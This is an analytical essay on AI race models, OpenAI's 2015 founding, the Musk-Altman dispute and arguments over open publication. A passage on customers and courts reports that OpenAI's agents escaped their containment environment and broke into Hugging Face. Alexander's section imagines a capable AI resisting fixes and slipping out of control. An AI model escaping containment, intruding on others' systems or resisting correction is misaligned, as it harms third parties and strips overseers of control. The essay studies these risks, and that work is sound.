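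Gan is also less hopeful about a single careful laboratory. If only one of the three slows to the jointly best pace, the other two slow only partly, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If the laboratory slows only slightly, the others may even speed up when the prize is small compared with what they expect to earn anyway. OpenAI was much smaller than a third of the industry when it began, so its restraint would presumably have achieved less.

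### An experiment on falling behind

All these results depend on assumptions about how people in a race behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to observe that behavior in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round whatever the other player chose. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe.

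Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

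Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions came true. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing these results. In one regression, if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%.

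That result is fragile. It is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). A simpler regression gives a slight result in the opposite direction, perhaps because people get ahead by playing Unsafe.

The finding that players copied each other is better supported. When players had chosen Safe in the previous round, their odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if their rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. Even this effect was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the type of regression that the researchers had registered.

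The copying resembles the step-by-step cuts in the Armstrong model, which gives the model some support. But every participant had a rival throughout, so the experiment did not test whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models are mostly about disasters that harm everyone. Members of the public playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives with lawyers and shareholders.

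### One prize or many products

The most obvious objection to describing this competition as a race is that the firms of 2015 sold many products and did not compete for a single prize. Google and Facebook could both offer good photo search and keep their users. Google released a smart speaker after Amazon did and still found customers.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects safety. A race takes a fixed number of rounds. Teams can earn a small benefit in every round and a large prize at the end, and teams that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. If the benefit is 4 and the prize is 10,000, the prize in a 100-round race is worth 100 per round, far more than the benefit. Unsafe behaviour then spreads unless setbacks are very likely. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and teams that follow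 safety rules can do better.

In the short race, there is also a range of risk in which teams behave unsafely although they would all benefit from safety. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, safe development is better for the group once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but teams choose it on their own only above 78%. Han and colleagues think regulation is useful between those values and warn that it could do harm where the risk is lower.

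The objection therefore works well against applying the Armstrong model to email replies and photo albums, where regular earnings mattered, but less well against the founders' real worry, AGI. Someone who expects the first AGI to give its owner a lasting advantage believes there is a single prize, and no evidence from the 2015 market could prove them wrong.

Firms can also race without a final prize. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms earn profits continuously, and each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. The danger begins when the better system exceeds what safety research can handle, and it grows as the gap widens. The firms race when the danger is low, but if it is high enough, each slows down to protect its future profits, knowing that the other has the same reason to.

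In between, both racing and restraint can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh were responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Their results suggest that firms might slow down without a government forcing them to, but only if they take the danger seriously.

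### Customers and courts

Firms also have ordinary reasons to be careful. A faulty product can drive away customers, lead to lawsuits or bring new regulation. Google's caution with Smart Reply is an example.

Han and colleagues' model penalises unsafe teams in two ways. A team may lose a round's earnings if someone finds out what it is doing, or lose everything in a setback. Safe behaviour spreads if these penalties are likely enough, but the researchers chose the probabilities themselves, so the model shows only what punishment could achieve. The punishments of 2015 and 2016 were mild. Microsoft, for instance, released another chatbot in the same year as Tay.

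In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined the legal and economic incentives that AI firms face. According to Bova and colleagues' summary of their work, some of these incentives encourage firms to save on costly safety measures, and existing competition law is unlikely to correct this on its own.

Punishment also comes after the damage. That is enough for a product fault that a firm can apologise for and repair, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. An incident in the summer of 2026 fell between the two. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

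So a failure did slow a leading firm down, at least for a time. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He would have had no reason to write that if customers and courts were already restraining firms enough.

### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could help to create one. Bova and colleagues share this concern and mostly write "competition" instead. In the Armstrong model, talk of a race could do harm by raising the enmity between teams. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.25. If talk of winners and losers raises that enmity to 0.5, the safety level falls to 0.4, although neither team's technology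 has changed. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such talk might do harm just by convincing each firm that the other will never slow down.

The clearest example concerns states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that many people in the United States already believe the country is in a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall et al. write that China did not appear set on such a race, and they advise the United States not to provoke one.

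Talk of an AI race does not explain all of the competition between the firms. They bid against one another for Hinton's company in 2012, years before anyone was making speeches about a race. A new laboratory's hiring also signals to other firms that it is competing with them, however tactfully it describes itself. According to Altman, DeepMind was preparing counteroffers before OpenAI had announced itself.

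## Why did OpenAI's founders think a new laboratory was needed?

In 2015 the founders' main fear was that Google would build AGI before anyone else. They often mentioned Google and DeepMind in emails that have since become public. But nobody in those emails argued that competition was making the firms careless, which is the danger described in models of AI races. Musk's distrust of Google went back to the end of 2013, when he heard that it was about to buy DeepMind.

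### DeepMind's sale and its ethics board

Hassabis had always told DeepMind's staff that the company would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that he changed his mind once the large firms began bidding for researchers. He and his co-founders would sell only if the buyer agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google.

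Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but would not give a price. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted $400 million, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million, and Metz and colleagues later gave $650 million. Payne also described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent and reported that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself.

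Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop its sale to Google. In an hour-long video call, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk objected to one man controlling AI, and his objection would have applied just as much if Google had had no competitors.

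Google took a long time to set up the ethics board. Hassabis was still working on it in late 2014, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. Metz and colleagues report that it first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson, who calls it a safety council, reports that it never met again and that Musk thought it was worthless.

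According to Isaacson, this disappointment led Musk to look for other ways to counter Google. But if the August date is right, Musk had agreed to the outline of a new laboratory seven weeks before the board first met, so he was helping to oversee DeepMind while planning a competitor to it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended the meeting and later helped to fund OpenAI. Neither account explains why the board stopped meeting, but this conflict of interest would have given Google a good reason to end the meetings.

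Google also kept the members' names secret, although Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, said he had told Page that he agreed with calls to publish them. In April 2016 the blog pbokelly (2016) quoted a press profile in which Hassabis expected to disclose the names "shortly". He was also trying to set up an external board shared by several companies. More than two years after the sale, outsiders still could not judge whether the existing board had any power.

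### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a simpler explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the court that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A jury rejected the lawsuit the following month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

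The argument with Page very likely took place. Isaacson described it in 2023, before Musk sued, as did Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two guests from the party where they say it happened. The most damaging detail rests on Musk's testimony alone. In The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Musk testifies that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. In Isaacson's version, Page took a much less alarming philosophical position, asking why a conscious machine would be less valuable than a conscious person. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) write in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that CNN asked Google for comment, and they report no reply.

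The two accounts also date the quarrel differently, and neither date fits Musk's explanation well. Metz and colleagues place it at a party for his 44th birthday in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to his plan. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Fortune (2023) notes that Page was still saying in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. The two men may have had the same argument more than once. The quarrel probably strengthened Musk's commitment to the project, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

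Musk also testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. The earliest public email on the subject is from Altman, though the two may have talked about it before.

### Altman's proposal

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn about as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

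The fuller plan Altman sent on 24 June is also in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest kind of future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

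Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman thought the head of the research team should probably not be one of them. He also wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, so they would have less reason to push a product out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

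The plan would have spread the benefits of AI widely, but five wealthy people from the American technology industry would have made the final decisions about a technology that Altman expected to change everyone's life. They might have used it better than Google's shareholders, but the plan gave no one outside the group a way to overrule or replace them.

### Legal form, dangerous technology and the $1 billion figure

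By 20 November the plan had changed to a Delaware non-profit with a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders by majority vote. Sutskever was also about to become research director, so Altman had dropped his June suggestion to separate running the research from overseeing it.

Altman also proposed a bylaw requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. Their contracts would refer to this rule. It was the most concrete safety measure in the founding emails, but it covered only release. Researchers could still build a dangerous system, and the rule did not address the pressure in a race to build faster and less carefully.

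Musk did not comment on the rule in his reply. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he objected that giving people both a non-profit salary and shares in start-ups would confuse their incentives. He thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corporation is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

Both sides in the lawsuit have used this history selectively. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and chose not to, and Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that his lawyers showed the jury a founding document in which OpenAI declared that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. OpenAI (2024) published the November email under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". But in a July 2017 message included in the same post, Brockman reported that Musk considered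 the non-profit form "def the right one early on". Musk seems to have preferred a company in November 2015, accepted a non-profit, and later thought it had been the right form at first.

On 22 November Musk told Brockman that the announcement needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The founders did not expect to need that much soon, so the sum was partly a message to potential recruits and competitors. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Musk gave $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020, about 4% of the figure he had suggested.

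### The announcement of 11 December 2015

In its public announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that could focus on benefiting humanity because it had no need to make money. It said that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, but that when this happened, it would be important to have a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. A reader could infer a criticism of Google from this, but the announcement named no rival. The founders also expected to work with companies on new technology.

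Earlier drafts of OpenAI's announcement were blunter. On 8 December Musk wanted to promise that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated", and Altman's draft warned against AI "in the hands of the few". The published text replaced both with a positive aim, that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) copied those words in *OpenAI Announced* the same day. The version now on OpenAI's website has "as possible", without "safely".

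Musk was more direct with the founding team, writing a few hours after the launch that organisations they knew well outmanned and outgunned OpenAI "by a ridiculous margin". Brockman had wanted OpenAI to appear neutral to appeal to researchers, many of whom had friends or former colleagues at Google. The neutral tone is therefore poor evidence that the founders were not thinking about rivals.

The backers were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Y Combinator's research arm, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Amazon Web Services. Thiel had been DeepMind's first major investor. Amazon was one of the platform firms, so OpenAI's funding was not entirely independent of them, although its ownership was. The announcement said that the backers had committed $1 billion and that OpenAI would spend only a tiny fraction of it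 in the next few years. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, described the money as "donated", but it had only been committed.

Higginbotham welcomed the laboratory but asked why nobody from outside the technology industry was taking part. She suggested including people from Washington and activists from communities that biased software had already harmed. Her criticism also applies to the governing group Altman had proposed in June.

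### Concentration of power

The founders gave several reasons for distrusting the large firms. Fear of concentrated power is the one best supported by the emails. That fear was the reason for Altman's phrase "someone other than Google", and it also influenced the search for a name. Musk suggested "Freemind" as a contrast to DeepMind, which he associated with "one ring to rule them all", according to Big Technology. In February 2016 he wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

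Musk claimed at the trial that Google had had all the money, computers and talent in AI, with "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). This is an exaggeration, since Microsoft won the ImageNet contest in 2015, Facebook had LeCun's laboratory, and Baidu had built one of the largest machines for training neural networks. But Google did own two of the strongest research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. That would matter a great deal if the first AGI gave its owner lasting control, because a close second place would then be worth little.

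Hassabis may really have wanted a single laboratory to develop AGI on behalf of humanity and make sure it was safe before release. Rosa Del Mar (2026) attributes this claim to his biographer Mallaby, but it is a website of machine-written notes and so a weak source. Mallaby thought that OpenAI's founding made the plan implausible. A single careful laboratory is also the safest arrangement in most models of AI races, so Hassabis could have seen the plan as a precaution even though Musk saw it as a danger.

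Someone would have to control the new laboratory, so the problem of control remained. Less than two years after OpenAI was founded, the founders' worry about Google had become a worry about Musk, one of their own. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, in an email listed by Tech Emails, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company, and the others refused because that would have given one person control of the technology.

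The founders' other answer was to have many AI systems. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman discussed over dinner whether the world would be safer with a few systems owned by big corporations or with many independent ones. They chose many, because the systems could check one another. Their reasoning assumes that defending against a harmful AI is about as easy as attacking with one. It also fits poorly with the mission of June 2015, since a laboratory that creates the first general AI has the only one, at least for a while.

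### Carelessness about safety

The emails of 2015 contain almost nothing about how Google or DeepMind handled safety. Nobody mentioned a test that Google had skipped or a product it had released too early, although the Google Photos failure had been in the news that summer. Musk objected to Page's attitude. Gold and colleagues quote Musk's testimony that Page was not "sufficiently caring about AI safety".

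According to Musk and Isaacson, Page thought that machines replacing humans might be an acceptable result. If they are right, this is a different problem from carelessness, because a careless person wants the same result as everyone else but takes too little trouble to get it. A company run on Page's reported view would be dangerous even if it had no rivals and took all the time it wanted. Slowing the race would not help, and the obvious remedy would be to give someone else authority over the company's decisions.

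The charge does not fit DeepMind's leaders well either. By Isaacson's account, Hassabis himself told Musk in 2012 that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity, and Musk invested in DeepMind for that reason. To get an ethics board, DeepMind's founders then accepted less money from Google than Facebook had offered. One could still doubt their ability to hold Google to its promises, but that doubt is about Google's ownership of DeepMind rather than about DeepMind's leaders.

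Musk later cited the failure of Microsoft's chatbot, Tay. In April 2016, a New York Times employee asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote that Tay showed how quickly AI could turn "incredibly negative". He said the wise course was to be cautious and to make sure that no one company or person controlled the technology, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

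Tay came too late to influence the founding, and it supports only the advice to test systems. Tighter control by Microsoft would have prevented the trouble, so the case is, if anything, a reason against handing a system to as many people as possible.

### The profit motive

OpenAI emphasised concerns about the profit motive more in public than in private. The announcement mentioned freedom from financial obligations twice in its opening lines, and Higginbotham read it as a response to the commercial interests that guided research at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. But in the emails, Musk was willing to set up an ordinary company, and Altman wanted researchers to be able to earn a lot.

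Commercial pressure can distort research. Facebook refused DeepMind's conditions, which suggests that it did not want outsiders limiting how it used any company it bought. But a firm that sells products can also lose customers, which was one reason Google was cautious with Smart Reply. If the published accounts are accurate, Page's argument with Musk was about his vision of the future, not profit, and he would presumably have held the same vision at a non-profit.

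Being a non-profit did not make OpenAI less competitive. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to work with "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. The website longform.social reports that at the trial OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, produced another email from that year, in which Musk wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because DeepMind was moving so fast. Savitt told the jury that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the race with Google. Savitt was arguing on OpenAI's behalf, but the 2016 emails mostly support his claim, though they are also consistent with Musk sincerely fearing what would happen if Google won.

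### "It's going to happen anyway"

Altman's argument of 25 May leaves out several steps. People may be able to delay a technology they cannot stop, and a delay would give safety researchers more time. The argument also requires the new laboratory to be better than Google by enough to outweigh any harm it does by joining the race.

Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AI permanently. The methods were in published papers and the chips were on sale, so a ban would have had to hold in every country for decades. A delay was more realistic, judging by his own estimates. He thought about 50 people mattered most, and most of them worked for a handful of companies. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post from earlier that year, he guessed that superhuman machine intelligence was probably still decades away. If so, there was time to try something else before building a competitor.

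The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much safer the newcomer would have to be. In the example with high enmity, a third team added 11.4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the newcomer won a third of the time, its victories would have to be about 34 percentage points less likely to end in disaster than the other teams' victories just to cancel out that increase, even if the extra safety did not slow it down. A laboratory too weak to add this risk would also be too weak to keep Google from being first. The calculation leaves out any harm from Google's sole control.

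Any new entrant can make the same argument. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010 believing that their understanding of the risks uniquely placed them to protect the world. OpenAI's founders then used similar reasoning against DeepMind. In 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he was starting his own AI company, xAI, because he needed to focus on making AI safe. The judge in his lawsuit called it "ironic" that he warned of extinction while building a company in the same field.

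Each new laboratory also makes the next one's claim of inevitability a little more accurate. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, partly because the number of organisations building it was rising quickly. OpenAI was one of those organisations, and its success had encouraged others.

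The argument would still be a good one if a founder could show that the new laboratory was likely to win, that it would behave much better than the others, and that its rivals would not speed up in response. Nobody tried to show this in the public emails of 2015, though the founders had probably come across the objection. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, and that both had met him at least once in 2015. They may have discussed the objection with him in person.

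In July 2026 Musk told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI may have had the opposite of its intended effect, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then he was competing with OpenAI and had sued it, which gave him a reason to criticise it, but the admission also reflects on his own judgement.

### Regulation

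In a post published less than three months before he proposed the laboratory, Altman called on all governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency in the United States because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March.

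Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without having to reveal how the systems worked. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to use computers not connected to any network, submit parts of their code to outside review, and have a person approve every step by which a program improved itself. Governments would also pay for research by groups that complied, especially research on safety. Altman admitted that the proposals were not nearly specific enough and doubted that the technical safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

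He also answered the usual objection that regulation would let another country develop the technology first. He wrote that American companies had such a large head start and so many talented people that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to make them lose their lead. This is hard to reconcile with the urgency of his May email, because if the leading firms were all American and well ahead, the US government could have slowed them for a while without letting another country overtake them.

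Musk told Isaacson that he had explained the danger to President Obama in a private meeting in May 2015, and that Obama understood it but was not going to act. At the trial he added that AI was not yet good enough to seem "scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Only Musk's side of the conversation is public, but a president with under two years left in office would plausibly not create an agency to control something most experts expected to be decades away.

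The founders could start a laboratory within months with their own money, though it would add one more competitor. A regulatory agency could have restrained every American firm, but creating one needed an act of Congress. They saw the two as complementary, and Altman promised in May that the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". But in June he advised holding back an open letter on regulation until the laboratory was running, because he expected more people to support it then.

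### Working inside the firms

The founders could also have tried to influence Google from within. Researchers there had the data and the computers, and any precaution Google adopted would apply to the organisation the founders thought most likely to succeed. DeepMind's founders had chosen this approach when they sold their company to Google on conditions.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before the sale, while Facebook was still bidding. Once Google owned the company, Musk, who had invested so that he could watch DeepMind's work, no longer had a stake in it. The ethics board kept its membership secret and met once, which gave outsiders little reason for confidence. These facts are a serious argument for a laboratory that Google could not buy, but the strongest evidence came after OpenAI's founders had made their decision, because the board had not yet met when Musk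 agreed to Altman's plan in June 2015.

In 2015 Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Such grants for safety research could help whichever laboratory came first without adding a competitor, but they left Google in the lead, the outcome Altman and Musk most wanted to prevent.

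## Would open publication make the race safer?

OpenAI's founders thought they could make AI safer by giving their work away. On the day of the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said that they had debated the question quite a bit. *Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quotes Altman's answer at length. Altman said that most people are good and together they contain the few who are not, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. In a longer extract in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk also told Levy that OpenAI would be very focused on safety, so he evidently saw no conflict between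 safety and openness.

Altman promised Levy more than OpenAI had put in writing. He said everyone would be able to use anything the group developed, even an AI that surpassed human intelligence. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In June, Altman had told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source.

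Brockman repeated the founders' argument in answers he drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016, writing that many agents could keep any one bad actor in check, but only if they had "about the same capabilities". Publishing code does not guarantee similar capabilities, because Google could run the same code on far more computers than almost anyone else. Brockman also wrote that he would not claim to have all the answers.

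### "Safely" in the founding statement

OpenAI's founding statement almost certainly read "as is possible safely" before it read "as possible", the wording now on OpenAI's website. The copy Conn posted for the Future of Life Institute, dated the day of the launch, has the longer wording. A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. They also appear in Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* and, on 16 December, in Future Timeline (2015).

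Two other pages from that month have "as possible", but neither reliably shows what OpenAI's website said at the time. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) has the date of the launch, but its quotation splices together phrases from different paragraphs of the announcement. Alexander's essay of 17 December quotes the shorter wording, but an early copy with a different opening shows that he later edited the essay. OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped "safely" sometime after the launch, though the surviving copies do not show exactly when or why.

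### Alexander's objection

Alexander began with an imaginary history. In 1920, a group of elites fears that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, because only a few places have uranium. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, without uranium, and send the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

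He thought the main danger, which Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed, was that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligent AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him and give him a large enough lead. But if he publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI while Dr. Good is still testing. Publication shrinks the capability gap that, in the formal race model, lets a leader take precautions.

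How bad this would be depends on how suddenly AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander discussed three of the four combinations in the table. The fourth, gradual improvement and difficult control, extends his reasoning.

| | AI improves gradually | AI improves suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Control is easy | Many people have similar AIs, and openness prevents a monopoly | Whoever acts first wins, and published research could help Dr. Evil do it |
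| Control is hard | Careless developers move fastest, but people have time to notice faults | A careless developer loses control of an AI before anyone can respond |

Alexander gave several reasons to expect a sudden jump, which he called a hard takeoff. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but hominids then needed only tens of thousands of years to develop nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had the few basic principles behind an AI as clever as a cow, they could reach human intelligence largely by adding simulated neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying the number of neurons by ten.

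He was partly right, since bigger networks did turn out to be much more capable. But each tenfold increase in size made training far more expensive, and progress took years and a long series of models. The decade after his essay looked more like the gradual column, though this does not rule out a later jump, especially if AI systems take over the research.

He illustrated the control problem with Google Maps. Excellent engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people used it every day, yet it still occasionally directed someone off a cliff. Google could quietly fix such a fault, but a much more capable AI might resist the fix. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow would not reveal everything a superhuman one could do. If the step between them was short, developers would need to do a lot of careful testing just before taking it, and publication would leave them no time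 for that.

Alexander also questioned whether people needed openness to protect them from a dominant AI company. Microsoft had dominated with Windows, he argued, and competitors had still overtaken it. If a company became too powerful, he expected the government to break it up or regulate it. He thought a company could escape this only in a hard takeoff, where its AI became stronger than the US military before anyone noticed. Even then, he would have preferred Google ruling the world to human extinction, and he thought publication was most dangerous in a hard takeoff.

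Alexander compared how bad a lasting monopoly of power and extinction would be, but not how likely each was. Someone who thinks the monopoly is probable and extinction very unlikely could accept everything else in the essay and still favour openness. Alexander also relied heavily on the government to restrain a company that might have great influence over it.

Alexander thought OpenAI was making a mistake, but he was less sure of its motives. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying and that teams were advancing faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble by people who saw no other way to get any safety research done. He hoped its leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

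Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need a very large amount of computing, so a careless person with the plans would not have the equipment to use them. He wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects, since only large projects could succeed. Hibbard was right about the scale of computing, but his reply works less well for trained weights than for published methods. Training a large network takes far more computing than running the finished one, and someone who downloads the weights can use the result without doing the training.

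### Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The correspondent wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within an hour.

He fairly summarised the essay as arguing that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing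 everything was the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Within a month of the launch, two of the founders had agreed by private email that OpenAI should become more secretive as its work became more important. Altman's promise that everyone would be able to use even a superhuman AI does not fit with this. Neither does Sutskever's reason for sharing in the meantime, which was hiring, although a short email may not contain everything he thought. OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit, in which he complained about the secrecy around its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog on 6 March.

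OpenAI partly disclosed the policy. In his answers for Wired, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved these answers too. When it had 60 staff, OpenAI wrote on its mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

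The stated mission had also changed. In December 2015 the founders wanted to distribute AI itself. In a post on its technical goals the following June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and distributing "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. A company can distribute benefits, such as cheap medicines or a share of its profits, without publishing any code. It also keeps the power to decide who gets them, and the founders had originally objected to Google having that kind of power.

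Sutskever's plan left open who would decide that AI was close, and what competitors would have learned from OpenAI's papers by then. A later critical essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that OpenAI had already made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible rival, and that OpenAI's published results would help others become rivals too, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

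### Bostrom's analysis

Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the race model, published the most thorough treatment of the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2016). The paper first appeared as a technical report, and *Global Policy* published it in 2017. Bostrom thanked many people for comments, including DeepMind's three founders. He usually used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code and publishing scientific ideas as promptly as practicable.

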